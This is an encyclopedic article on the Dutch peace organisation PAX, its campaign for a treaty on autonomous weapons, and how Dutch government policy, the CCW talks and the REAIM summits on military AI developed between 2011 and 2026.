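# PAX and the Stop Killer Robots campaign in Dutch debates on military AI

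## What PAX is and what treaty it wants

PAX is a peace organisation based in the Netherlands that works with local partners in conflict areas and campaigns for disarmament. Its disarmament work covers who develops weapons, who invests in their makers, who trades them and who fires them. Since 2013 it has pressed the Dutch government to support international rules on autonomous weapons, which campaigners call killer robots. Successive governments have shared much of PAX's concern but have often disagreed with it about how to address the problem.

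The organisation's first paper on the subject dates from May 2011, when it was still called IKV Pax Christi. In *Onbemand maakt onbemind?*, Oudes and Zwijnenburg (2011) explored the debate over drones and robots in warfare. The English edition, *Does unmanned make unacceptable?* (IKV Pax Christi, 2011), examines what these machines mean for civilians living where armies deploy them. The report was mainly about drones, but *Killer robots*, an article from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, notes that it also dealt with fully autonomous weapons.

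PAX then helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that formed in October 2012 and went public in April 2013. Human Rights Watch coordinated it until 2021. As of 2026, the coalition has more than 300 member organisations in over 75 countries, according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*, and PAX holds one of the twelve seats on its steering committee. PAX has also taken part in the UN talks on these weapons in Geneva since 2014, sometimes speaking for itself and sometimes for the whole coalition.

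### Autonomous weapons and human control

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without further human intervention. PAX's *Killer Robots* explains that the user therefore does not know exactly where and when an attack will take place. An armed drone under remote control is different because an operator still picks the target.

Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* notes that a few weapons of this kind have existed for years, within narrow limits on where and how long they operate. PAX's *Stop Killer Robots* (2015), a policy paper in Dutch, names three forerunners: Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun, which respond automatically to incoming projectiles, and an armed sentry robot on the border between the two Koreas. It is less clear whether anyone has used a system without such narrow limits. PAX points to a UN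 report on the Kargu, an attack drone in Libya that could strike without a data link to its operator. Yet Swissinfo reported in September 2026 that the UN and the Red Cross could not confirm that such weapons had ever been used. Even if a drone carries AI, a person may have approved the strike.

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to every weapon used in war. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and to hold back when they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military gain. PAX and many governments hold that applying these rules requires "meaningful human control", which means enough human involvement for the user to foresee an attack's effects and judge whether they are lawful and ethical.

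States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which bans or restricts weapons that cause unjustifiable suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Its parties decide by consensus, so a few states can hold up the rest. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) records that the discussion spread from Geneva to the UN General Assembly in New York in 2025. On 21 November 2026 a CCW conference agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years. *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes this as well short of the binding ban that many states wanted.

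Decision-support systems differ from autonomous weapons in that the software analyses data or proposes targets, while a person formally takes the decision. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, policymakers began to pay particular attention to these systems because of their reported use in Gaza and Ukraine. The best-known case is Lavender, which Israel used to generate lists of suspected Hamas militants. In a profile by Radboud University (2026), the Dutch scholar Tine Molendijk cites military personnel who sometimes had only twenty seconds to check a target, and concludes that meaningful human control was absent in those cases. Because a person approves each name, Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, and a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover it, even where the human check is close to a formality.

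### From a preventive ban to a ban with rules

PAX's first demand was simpler than the one it makes today. In 2015 it asked the Netherlands to work for a ban on developing, producing and using lethal autonomous weapons before any army had them, and to declare a national moratorium. As a precedent, it cited the CCW protocol on blinding lasers, which states had banned before anyone produced them. PAX opposed a case-by-case approach because, it argued, people can always think up a scenario in which such a weapon looks defensible, but most of these scenarios are hypothetical and none answers the ethical objection. It also rejected the argument that limits on area and time would make the weapons lawful, since a place without civilians may soon fill with refugees.

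The international campaign, Stop Killer Robots, was still using similar language in late 2019, when it described its aim as to "preemptively ban fully autonomous weapons". It now seeks a treaty "to prohibit and regulate" them. PAX had made the same change by 2021. It explains its new position most fully in *Waarom een verdrag voor autonome wapens noodzakelijk is* ("Why a treaty on autonomous weapons is necessary"), an undated brief that must come from 2021, because in it PAX refers to the CCW review conference at the end of that year as still to come.

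PAX's proposed ban changed less than the wording suggests. The weapons it wanted to outlaw in 2015 were, by its own definition, those without meaningful human control, and it still wants to outlaw them. It later added a category of weapons that pick their targets from sensor data but that people can still control, and proposed rules for their use. These rules include the limits on area and time that PAX had judged inadequate in 2015. The two papers can be reconciled, because PAX writes in the later one that no single measure is enough. But PAX did make a concession on supervision. In 2015 it classed any weapon that attacked unsupervised as a killer robot, whereas under the later scheme such a weapon might be legal if the other safeguards were strong enough.

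PAX also became less committed to the CCW as the forum for a treaty. In 2015 it wanted an additional protocol to that convention. By 2021 it was urging the Netherlands to negotiate a treaty outside it with like-minded states if consensus could not be reached, as governments had done for landmines and cluster munitions.

### The proposed treaty

The treaty PAX describes would cover every weapon system in which the processing of sensor data, rather than a person, determines the specific target, place and time of an attack. It would include such weapons even if someone could still call off the strike, and PAX objected to the Dutch government's definition on this point.

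The treaty PAX wants would ban two kinds of weapon outright. The first is any system that nobody can use under meaningful human control. PAX gives the example of a weapon that changes its own critical parameters through machine learning while in action, so that whoever launched it can no longer tell what it will attack. The second is any system whose target profile, the pattern of sensor readings that triggers an attack, represents a human being. PAX objects to these weapons on grounds of dignity, because they reduce a person to zeros and ones and no human takes an active part in the decision.

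All other weapons within the treaty's scope would be legal only under meaningful human control. PAX sorts the requirements into three types:

- Decision-making requirements concern the user, who must understand the surroundings and how the system works, and must have enough time for a considered decision.
- Technical requirements concern the design. The system must be predictable and reliable and must pass usable information to its operator. PAX adds, as a possibility, that a person should be able to intervene after activation.
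- Operational requirements restrict the use: which types of target, how large and what kind of area, how long the system stays active, and how much time may pass between a person's legal assessment and the use of force.

States would combine these according to the situation. PAX also wants the treaty to include verification, for instance by an international group of experts, and export controls on some technologies. Its model for components with civilian uses is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which regulates the military use of chemicals without unduly hindering industry.

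PAX mentions the open sea and the city as places that may call for different degrees of control, but does not elaborate. The following illustration of the contrast uses hypothetical figures and a hypothetical munition that circles over an area and dives on any source of a particular military radar signal.

At sea, a commander sends the munition, which nobody can recall, into a square twenty kilometres on each side for two hours to attack a type of radar that only enemy warships carry. A merchant ship may well enter the square in that time, but it does not emit the radar signal, so it is in danger only if it is close to a warship. The commander knows what the munition will hit and roughly who else is in the area, and can weigh the likely damage before launch. The narrow target type and the empty surroundings largely make up for the inability to recall the munition.

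If the enemy puts the same radar on a truck in a city and the commander launches with the same settings, the sensor will work just as well. But the truck may be beside a hospital or in traffic, and the square covers hundreds of streets. The commander cannot foresee what will surround the truck at the moment of impact, so nobody has weighed the civilian harm, and the launch would break the treaty. To comply, the commander might confine the munition to one industrial block under observation, cut the two hours to five minutes, limit the target to a single truck that someone has already identified, and keep a video link with the power to abort. If the enemy jams the link, the commander may have to call off the attack. If someone changes the target profile to a person with a rifle, PAX would ban the weapon both at sea and in the city, whatever the safeguards.

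PAX does not say how large an area is too large or how many minutes are too many. Negotiators would have to set these thresholds or leave them to commanders, and leaving them to commanders comes rather close to the case-by-case judgement that PAX distrusted in 2015. Keaten (2026), in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, reported that the UN and the Red Cross also want a combination of bans and restrictions. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* criticises a "ban or bust" mentality, a criticism that fits PAX's 2015 position better than its current one.

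### Ethics, security and the fear of falling behind

PAX's main objection is ethical. It wrote in 2015 that handing a machine the decision to kill means handing over morality, and that this violates the dignity of the person under attack, the soldiers involved and the public in whose name they act. It argues that humans, unlike machines, have a conscience and can answer for their mistakes. Defenders of the weapons reply that robots feel no hatred and take no revenge. PAX answers that robots also lack compassion, which sometimes stops a soldier from firing. PAX would maintain its ethical objection even if a machine could obey the law perfectly, so no improvement in accuracy would resolve it.

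This reasoning fits the ban on weapons that target people very closely, but it fits the rest of the proposal less well. The radar-seeking munition in the illustration kills the warship's crew, and no human chose that ship at that moment. PAX distinguishes weapons by their target profile, and one could ask why the sailors' dignity should count for less because the sensor was looking for their radar. PAX's best answer is probably that under meaningful human control a person has still judged this attack and its effects, only earlier and in more general terms.

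PAX argues that autonomous weapons threaten international security. A government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may go to war more readily, and voters may object less when fewer soldiers die. Rival states would enter an arms race. The weapons would spread to armed groups, and hackers might take them over. PAX now adds the danger of "accidental war", in which autonomous systems start or escalate a conflict that nobody intended. These are all forecasts, for which PAX offers plausible mechanisms but little evidence. The argument about casualties is also too broad to justify a ban on autonomous weapons alone, since it applies to armed drones too, and PAX said explicitly in 2015 that it was not asking for a ban on those.

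In 2021 PAX responded to the objection that a country which gives up such weapons will be at a disadvantage against one that does not. It argued that any military advantage would be temporary because the technology spreads, and Dutch soldiers and civilians could then become targets themselves. It also argued that armies can have most of the benefit of autonomy while people stay in control, and that the Netherlands can defend itself against fully autonomous weapons in other ways, without crossing its own legal and moral lines. PAX concludes from the agreements on landmines and cluster munitions that a treaty most states join also affects the conduct of those that stay out.

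The second of these replies is the strongest, and the details of the proposal support it. Systems that shoot down incoming missiles target objects in a confined space, so they could probably remain in service under the rules. Countries would give up much less than the phrase "ban on killer robots" suggests. They would give up the most where human control slows the response or needs a radio link that the enemy can jam. PAX's reply is weaker there because it does not name the other means of defence it has in mind. An early lead can also matter even if the technology later spreads, since a war can be decided before the other side catches up.

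### What PAX says in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 diplomats in Geneva were working on a draft known as the rolling text, and PAX's arguments had become more technical too. On 3 September 2025 Roos Boer of PAX addressed the talks on behalf of Stop Killer Robots, in a statement that appears in PAX's *Machines should not decide on life and death* (2025). Boer welcomed the draft's passages on predictability and on limits to targets, duration and area. But the campaign was disappointed that states had dropped the idea of a general prohibition on systems without meaningful human control, and that the draft now tied control only to compliance with existing law. It considered merely limiting machine learning during an attack too weak, and repeated its call for a specific ban on systems that target people.

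PAX spoke in its own name during the next round, the session of 2–6 March 2026, which Varella (2026) covered in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. The American government had just blacklisted the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let its technology be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In *What role should AI play in decisions about life and death?*, PAX objected that the American debate now seemed to be in the hands of a minister and a few companies. Boer called on states to take the next step, "an international ban on autonomous weapons systems without meaningful human control".

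On 27 July 2026 Boer discussed AI in war on Dutch radio with Bart van den Berg, a defence expert at the Clingendael institute, and Marc Derksen, the founder of the drone-software company Intelic. NPO Radio 1's *AI als oorlogswapen* (2026) lists the guests, and its *AI speelt steeds grotere rol in oorlogen* reports what they said. Boer said that autonomous weapons should not use force against people. Van den Berg warned that target selection, which once took 2,000 people, now takes 20, and that the quality of the resulting target lists is open to question. Derksen saw an advantage in the speed, because an army that eliminates targets faster can end a war sooner. He also said that Intelic's drones always operate under meaningful human control, which Boer was glad to hear. Boer said that people can feel empathy and take responsibility when someone confronts them with a mistake, and that although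 one can give such values to an AI, "I think that humans are capable of ethics and AI is not."

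## The dispute over Dutch policy on autonomous weapons

In April 2015 the Dutch ministers of foreign affairs and defence sought advice on autonomous weapons from two independent bodies, the AIV, which advises on international affairs, and the CAVV, which advises on public international law. The ministers asked what part such weapons might play in military operations, how accountability for their use might change, and how to assess a UN expert's call for a moratorium. A joint committee led by Marcel Urlings, a retired lieutenant general, consulted four experts, including Miriam Struyk of PAX, but its report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (AIV/CAVV, 2015), did not adopt PAX's position.

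### The 2015 advice and PAX's objections

Specialists often classify weapons by the human's place in the "loop", the process of selecting and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, a person picks the target and the weapon only strikes it, as with many guided missiles. With a human on the loop, the weapon picks its own targets but a supervisor can step in. The Goalkeeper, a gun that defends frigates against incoming missiles, works this way. With a human out of the loop, nobody can stop the attack after activation. The advisers' examples include Israel's Harpy, a real weapon similar to the hypothetical radar-seeking munition described earlier.

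The advisers then distinguished between a narrow loop and a wider one. The narrow loop covers only what the weapon does by itself. The wider loop is the whole targeting process, in which people set objectives, choose the type of target and the weapon, plan the attack and consider the consequences for civilians. With the Harpy, humans are outside the narrow loop, but they have decided what the weapon may attack, where and for how long. The AIV/CAVV concluded that such a weapon does not really decide anything. Humans still decide to use force, but they do so earlier, when they activate the weapon, and the commander must know at that point how likely the sensors are to misread a signal.

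The cabinet adopted the advice in full on 4 March 2016. According to PAX, the ministers considered human control sufficient if a person influenced the programming, the selection of targets and the moment of activation. They regarded only fully autonomous weapons as unacceptable. They expected armies around the world to use autonomous weapons for attack as well as defence in the coming decades, and thought it enough to revisit the advice after five years.

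PAX replied in April with a policy brief, *Killer robots: het kabinet ziet het probleem niet…* ("Killer robots: the cabinet does not see the problem…"). PAX welcomed the emphasis on meaningful human control and the support for further talks in Geneva, but objected that the cabinet saw no urgency, used a definition so broad that it meant nothing, ignored the danger of proliferation, trusted weapon reviews too much and neglected ethics.

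To argue that the matter was urgent, PAX cited an open letter from more than 3,000 researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence, who expected that armies could deploy these weapons within years rather than decades. PAX found it strange for a government to wait when experts were asking for limits on their own field. Later events partly support both sides. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that drones able to strike targets independently have been used in a few instances, but there has been no widespread rollout. The researchers' forecast was therefore more accurate than the cabinet's less urgent view, although the cabinet's advisers did return to the subject in 2021, roughly on schedule.

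The objection to the definition concerned the wider loop. PAX asked who would set the limits that were supposed to provide human control. It asked whether a weapon might search for targets in one street or a whole country, for an hour or a month, and whether it might target anyone in uniform or every man over sixteen. PAX also argued that even careful limits can go out of date, because an enemy tank may drive into a populated area, refugees may come near it, or its crew may surrender when nobody can call the weapon back.

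The advisers' approach covers the first two of these cases. A commander who cannot foresee whether civilians will be near the tank must choose a smaller area or a shorter time, or not launch at all. Surrender is harder to deal with, because soldiers can lay down their arms within minutes and a sensor built to find their vehicle will not detect this. PAX had therefore found a real weakness in control that ends at activation.

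PAX also criticised the advice for its Dutch focus. It said the advisers and the cabinet had mainly considered how the Netherlands might use autonomous weapons responsibly, and had paid little attention to what dictators or armed groups might do with them, or to what would happen if they were used against the Netherlands. PAX also thought the cabinet had passed over the moral objections too easily. This complaint applies less to the advisers, who had written a separate chapter on ethics.

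### Two definitions and what they leave out

PAX has accused the government of defining human control too broadly and autonomous weapons too narrowly. The two complaints are linked, because a government that defines human control more broadly will consider fewer weapons to lack it.

Under the Dutch definition, a weapon was "autonomous" only if people could no longer stop the attack once it had begun. The AIV/CAVV describe this category as having "no possibility of human intervention to halt an attack". The definition leaves out every weapon that selects its own targets under supervision, even if the supervisor cannot press the abort button in time. The advisers acknowledged that the operator of a system like the Goalkeeper may be too slow to prevent a wrong engagement and may only be able to switch the system off afterwards. PAX's proposed treaty would cover such weapons because software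 still determines the target.

"Fully autonomous" meant something much more remote, a self-learning system that had escaped human control altogether. In the advisers' terms, humans would be "beyond the wider loop", with no say even in the type of target or the area of operation. PAX thought this so extreme that a ban on such systems would change little, because hardly any commander would want a weapon that sets its own tasks, and the weapons that armies do want would all fall outside the ban.

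The advisers' reasons follow from their view of control, in which a person who decides what a weapon may attack, where and for how long has made a judgement and can answer for it. The objection to machines deciding over life and death applies in full only when no person is involved anywhere in the process, which the advisers discussed as a possibility for the distant future. The reasoning is coherent, but PAX was right about its practical effect. A ban on such systems might still cover something, because the self-modifying weapon that PAX gives as an example of what to outlaw comes close to the Dutch category.

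In 2016 PAX still wrote that setting limits in advance could never be enough, legally, operationally or morally, and that humans had to be in control at the moment of selection and attack. The rules it has proposed since 2021 are fairly close to the "wider loop" approach, except that PAX wants a treaty to make the limits compulsory.

### Whether existing law is enough

The government's legal case started from a position the CAVV had taken before 2015, that the same legal framework applies to every weapon, however autonomous. A commander may not launch a Harpy into an area where it will probably hit civilians, just as a gunner may not shell that area. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to review new weapons before adopting them, to determine whether international law would prohibit their use. According to this argument, if states did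 this properly, they would reject weapons that cannot comply, and no new treaty would be necessary.

PAX disputes that anyone could be held to account in practice. If an autonomous weapon hits a school, the commander can point to the software, the programmer to the commander's settings and the manufacturer to conditions nobody had tested. The advisers saw "a shift in accountability instead of an accountability gap", with more responsibility falling on whoever decides to deploy the weapon. Their view is convincing when the commander could foresee the weapon's behaviour, but less so when the weapon is unpredictable, since it is hard to convict people of war crimes they neither intended nor expected. In September 2026 the defence committee of the Dutch House of Representatives asked how the cabinet handles the risks of unmanned systems, including legal responsibility, and the cabinet replied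 in October with *Risico's en regulering van onbemenste systemen en AI* (Dutch government, 2026).

PAX also argued that humanitarian law does little to stop states from developing, building or selling a weapon in peacetime, because it mostly governs the conduct of war. Article 36 reviews do take place in peacetime, but each state judges its own weapons. PAX pointed out that most states do not carry out such reviews and that even fewer report on them openly. The reviews also do not consider whether a weapon is ethically acceptable.

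PAX's best evidence is the history of landmines and cluster munitions, which had passed national reviews but later turned out to be indiscriminate or disproportionate. The general duty to spare civilians already applied to both, yet many states still found it necessary to write separate treaties. The fact that existing law applies to a weapon therefore does not show that the law is enough.

The comparison has limits. Landmines are recognisable objects that had killed or injured many thousands of people before states banned them, whereas autonomy is a way of using a weapon. The same munition may be acceptable at sea but unacceptable in a city. The landmine treaty is also a weaker precedent since Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave it. The precedents therefore support a complete ban less well than they support specific rules, which are most of what PAX now asks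 for.

### The policy change of 2022

In December 2020 Dutch scientists added to the pressure with an open letter urging the government to work for international rules. The government did not change its position at once. A 2021 parliamentary paper in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the state's collection of official publications, lists the Dutch aims as giving concrete meaning to human control and persuading more countries to accept the concept. According to the paper, arguments over whether there should be a new treaty were delaying progress on the substance. The Belgian chair of the expert group wanted to leave the question of form to the CCW review conference in December 2021.

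The AIV and CAVV published their second advisory report the same month. They now considered further regulation necessary, and recommended banning fully autonomous weapons and regulating partially autonomous ones, in which people still set the limits. The cabinet accepted this approach in June 2022. The table compares the cabinet's positions before and after that decision with PAX's proposal.

| Issue | Cabinet in 2016 | Cabinet from 2022 | PAX from 2021 |
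|---|---|---|---|
| New international rules | Not needed for now | Needed | Needed |
| Weapons beyond human control | Unacceptable | Ban on "fully autonomous" systems | Ban on all systems that nobody can use under meaningful human control |
| Other autonomous weapons | Existing law and weapon reviews | Further rules | Binding rules on design, decisions and use |
| Weapons that target people | No separate ban | No separate ban | Ban |
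| Legal form | No new treaty | Left open | Binding treaty |
| Forum | CCW | CCW | CCW if possible, otherwise outside it |

The government has accepted PAX's basic structure, in which states ban some weapons and regulate the rest, and has dropped its earlier view that existing law was sufficient for the time being. But it may still differ considerably from PAX on which weapons to ban. If "fully autonomous" keeps its old meaning, the Dutch ban covers few weapons that anyone is likely to build, and the policy's effect depends almost entirely on how strict the rules for the others are.

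The disagreement is clearer for weapons that target people. A sentry gun that fires at anyone who enters a fenced military zone might be lawful under the Dutch approach if people had chosen the zone, kept civilians out and supervised the gun. PAX would ban it. Humanitarian law allows soldiers to attack enemy fighters, so a government can reasonably ask why an attack triggered by a sensor should be treated differently. PAX bases its objection on dignity rather than on the number of casualties.

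A political declaration creates no treaty obligations, but states can agree on one faster and revise it more easily than a treaty. In 2025, the Dutch government still avoided committing to either form. In *UNGA 1C80*, a statement to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the Dutch ambassador recognised the "military necessity of autonomous capabilities" and called for "clear and technology-agnostic measures" where current law falls short. The ambassador said these measures would also give industry a framework for responsible innovation, but did not say in this passage whether they should take the form of a treaty.

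The cabinet said in its 2022 response, also published in Officiële Bekendmakingen, that it would stay with the CCW as the forum because all the relevant players take part in it. It added that the expert group had made progress despite its divisions, and that the most tangible result was eleven guiding principles that states had agreed on. The argument has some force, because a treaty without Russia and the United States would not bind two of the states that matter most. PAX is concerned that a forum in which every state has a veto may never produce a treaty.

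### The Dutch chair and the 2026 review conference

The Netherlands had put its faith in the CCW, and from 2024 to 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, chaired the convention's Group of Governmental Experts. The group was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so states could work on the content while still disagreeing about whether it should be binding. In a 2026 answer to parliamentary questions, the government described the goal as consensus on elements of future agreements, according to Officiële Bekendmakingen.

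Dutch policy is hard to infer from the work of a Dutch chair. In den Bosch needed the consent of governments that wanted a treaty and those that did not, and could hardly use the position to promote a national preference. The UN disarmament office's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* describes a meeting at which several delegates recalled the joint call by the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross for a binding instrument by the end of 2026. These delegates wanted that outcome, but it was not part of the chair's mandate.

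The group agreed on a non-binding text in early September 2026. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reports that the Netherlands welcomed it as a significant breakthrough, and that diplomats and arms control experts considered it the most substantial progress in more than a decade. The 128 countries behind the text were all the parties to the convention, and consensus means only that none of them blocked it. In The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, accuses the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the agreement. Stop Killer Robots had pointed out in August that the group was not discussing a ban on weapons that target people.

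The review conference in November had to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating new rules. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Løvold (2026) followed the bargaining in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, written for a newsletter from Lex International, which also campaigns for such rules. The original plan was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday this had become a "framework protocol", and during the night it became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three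 they had been removed.

The final mandate of 21 November is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years. States may still turn the result into a binding protocol, but they have not promised to, and any one of them can block it. ABC News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty.

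The Netherlands was not among the seven countries that proposed negotiations. This is weak evidence of reluctance, since it had just chaired the expert group and had reason to stay neutral. Neither ABC News nor Løvold reports which wording the Netherlands preferred that week. Belgium, also a NATO member, signed the proposal, so NATO membership did not prevent a country from signing.

Van Rooijen, speaking for the campaign rather than for PAX, which is a member, said that the delay put civilians at risk. In 2025 PAX had asked states to "start negotiations on a treaty", and the conference removed the commitment to do so. The outcome also strengthens PAX's case for a treaty outside the CCW. The government had stayed with the CCW mainly because Russia and the United States take part in it, and together those two countries kept the mandate weak. The government can still reply that the talks continue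 and that a treaty among willing states would not bind either country.

### Who moved Dutch policy

Dutch policy changed between 2016 and 2022 in the direction PAX wanted. The most direct cause was probably the second advisory report by the AIV and CAVV. The cabinet followed the advisers' conclusions both in 2016, when the advisers saw no need for new rules, and in 2022, when they saw one. The second report was due anyway, because the advisers had suggested a review after five years.

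The advisers consulted Struyk in 2015, and PAX sent its criticism to the ministers soon after the report came out. But the cabinet adopted the advice unchanged, so this access brought little influence at that stage. PAX may have helped to change the advisers' minds by 2021, though by then the scientists, the Red Cross and many governments were also calling for new rules, and its influence is hard to separate from theirs. The government conceded only demands that PAX shared with this wider group, and did not adopt a ban on weapons that target people or the proposal to leave the CCW if necessary.

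The evidence that PAX's arguments reached Parliament is clearer. In a debate published in Officiële Bekendmakingen, a member of the Socialist Party drew on an opinion piece in which Daan Kayser of PAX and others warned that a single country could veto rules in the CCW. The member asked whether the Netherlands should then take an initiative outside the convention, but the government has kept to the CCW.

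## The 2019 parliamentary motion and the REAIM summits

In 2019, the Dutch parliament asked the cabinet to pursue binding new rules, three years before the cabinet accepted that new rules were needed. The request came out of a debate on 24 April in the Tweede Kamer, the House of Representatives, about the American and Russian withdrawal from the INF treaty, the 1987 agreement in which Washington and Moscow gave up medium-range land-based missiles. The transcript, Tweede Kamer's *Bericht dat de VS en Rusland hebben aangekondigd het INF-verdrag*, includes a speech by Koopmans, a member for the governing party VVD. He warned that a new generation of weapons of mass destruction was in development, far cheaper and easier to build. He asked the foreign minister, Stef Blok, about defence against "drone swarms and killer robots", and then tabled a motion.

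### What the motion asked for

*Motie van het lid Koopmans c.s* (Koopmans, Van Helvert and colleagues, 2019) called on the government to work with like-minded countries as a "practical and realistic" driving force for a new "treaty or other binding international regulation", with as much support and as wide a reach as possible. The rules were to control the production, deployment, spread and use of "new potential weapons of mass destruction". The motion does not mention artificial intelligence or autonomous weapons. It defines the weapons as cheap, easy to make, able to kill on an unprecedented scale and outside the existing non-proliferation treaties.

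Blok replied that the government would gladly work towards this and left the decision to the House. On 14 May every party except Forum voor Democratie voted in favour, according to the Tweede Kamer's official record, *Stemmingen moties Bericht dat de VS en Rusland hebben aangekondigd het INF-verdrag* (2019).

PAX's *Breakthrough* presented the vote as a call for binding rules on new weapons, "including autonomous weapons or killer robots". PAX stressed that the proposal came from a governing party and had almost unanimous support. It also saw the vote as part of a trend, since the European and Belgian parliaments had adopted resolutions against killer robots in 2018. It hoped the government would now work towards a ban at the UN.

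PAX read the motion more broadly than its wording allows. The motion covers an autonomous weapon only if it could kill on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction. A swarm of thousands of cheap armed drones might qualify, but the Goalkeeper gun on a Dutch frigate would not. Still, PAX's reading was close to that of the motion's sponsor, Koopmans. In written questions to the minister in August 2019, he described the motion as covering weapons "such as drones and killer robots" (Koopmans and Blok, 2019, *Vragen van het lid Koopmans (VVD) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*).

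### From a treaty to a conference

Despite Blok's friendly reply, the cabinet did not take up the idea of a treaty. On 13 May, the day before the vote, Blok had written to the House that the cabinet did not favour extra rules drawn up only with possible future weapons in mind. He repeated this in September, in Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2019). He argued that existing law was sufficient for now and that new technologies were too diverse for one general treaty, which might also hold back useful civilian applications.

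In his answers to Koopmans a few days later, Blok also disputed the motion's premise. He was reluctant to call autonomous weapons "weapons of mass destruction", a term governments normally reserve for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He also argued that autonomy could make attacks more precise and so reduce civilian casualties. But he rejected fully autonomous weapons in advance, in the narrow Dutch sense of systems that carry out the whole targeting process alone.

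Blok offered a conference on standards for makers of commercial drones and work on separate agreements in several forums. Koopmans was not satisfied with the conference. At a later meeting in the Tweede Kamer, he asked whether it could also cover military weapons and whether the cabinet would bring concrete proposals.

By October 2021 the plan had changed. In the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2021), Knapen, then foreign minister, announced a conference on military AI as the next step in carrying out the motion. He wanted countries to take a concrete step towards agreements on norms, based on existing law, and called the conference a starting point rather than an end in itself. He also wanted to preserve the Dutch technological lead and a level playing field for Dutch companies.

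The conference, the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), took place in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) reported about 2,000 attendees from governments, companies, universities and civil society. AFP's *Killer AI?* (2023) reported that the organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. The summit produced a non-binding joint Call to Action.

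### Did the summit carry out the motion?

On 23 June 2023, Foreign Minister Hoekstra and Defence Minister Ollongren told the House that the government had carried out the Koopmans motion through REAIM (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*, 2023).

The wording of the motion gives the ministers some latitude. Parliament had asked the government to drive a process, with realism and broad support, rather than deliver a finished treaty. A meeting of 80 national delegations can reasonably count as preparation. The ministers also wrote that a broad dialogue was essential for eventually reaching effective international regulation.

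But Parliament wanted the process to lead to binding rules, and the Call to Action contains no binding rules and no proposal to negotiate any. In their letter, the ministers described their ultimate aim as international agreements on "normative frameworks" based on existing law, which need not be binding. They also said that REAIM was not an alternative platform for formal talks or decisions on autonomous weapons, so the Netherlands could not use it to pursue a treaty on the killer robots that Koopmans had in mind.

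The ministers could have made a better case by pointing to the CCW, where the Netherlands by then supported a ban on some autonomous weapons and rules for the rest. REAIM was at most a first step toward carrying out the motion.

In December 2025 the ministers of Defence and Foreign Affairs wrote that the Netherlands had started an international dialogue "at the request of the House", with a footnote to the Koopmans motion. Their letter, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Defensie en van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025), leaves out that the House had asked for a treaty or other binding rules. By then, however, the House had lowered its own demands. In December 2024 it adopted a motion by Olger van Dijk of the party NSC, which asked the government to keep a leading role in the dialogue on military AI and to reach international norms "if possible".

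### Three summits, three documents

REAIM met again in Seoul in September 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. All three outcome documents are voluntary. The texts became more practical over time, but the third received fewer signatures than the first two.

REAIM's *Call to Action*, from The Hague, mostly recognises problems and promises further discussion. It acknowledges that armies may fall behind if they adopt AI too slowly and may cause unintended harm if they adopt it too early. It says that humans must remain responsible for decisions and invites states to draw up national strategies.

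REAIM's *Blueprint for Action*, from the 2024 Seoul summit, is more specific about the dangers. It lists AI-enabled weapons and decision-support systems among the uses that deserve particular attention, and rules out transferring responsibility to machines. It also calls for human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons.

REAIM's *Pathways to Action*, from the A Coruña summit, reads more like a checklist for a defence ministry. It recommends training before a system enters service, tests for each defined use, legal reviews of weapons, audit trails and incident reports. It also suggests that each country might appoint a senior official for responsible AI. Decision-support systems should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". The document no longer includes the passage on nuclear weapons.

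| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| Main content | Shared concerns, further dialogue, national strategies | Principles and high-risk uses | Practical measures for states |
| Human role | Responsibility and oversight | "Appropriate" involvement, including control over the use of force | Involvement that suits the context; judgement not replaced |
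| Nuclear weapons | Not mentioned | Human control | Not mentioned |
| Endorsing states | 57 (March 2023) | 61 (December 2025) | 40 (26 February 2026); 45 on a later list |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | No | No |

The first count comes from Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* and the second from the ministers' letter of December 2025. The count of 40 and the record of American and Chinese support come from RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore. The longer, undated list is in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. About two-thirds of the countries on it are European.

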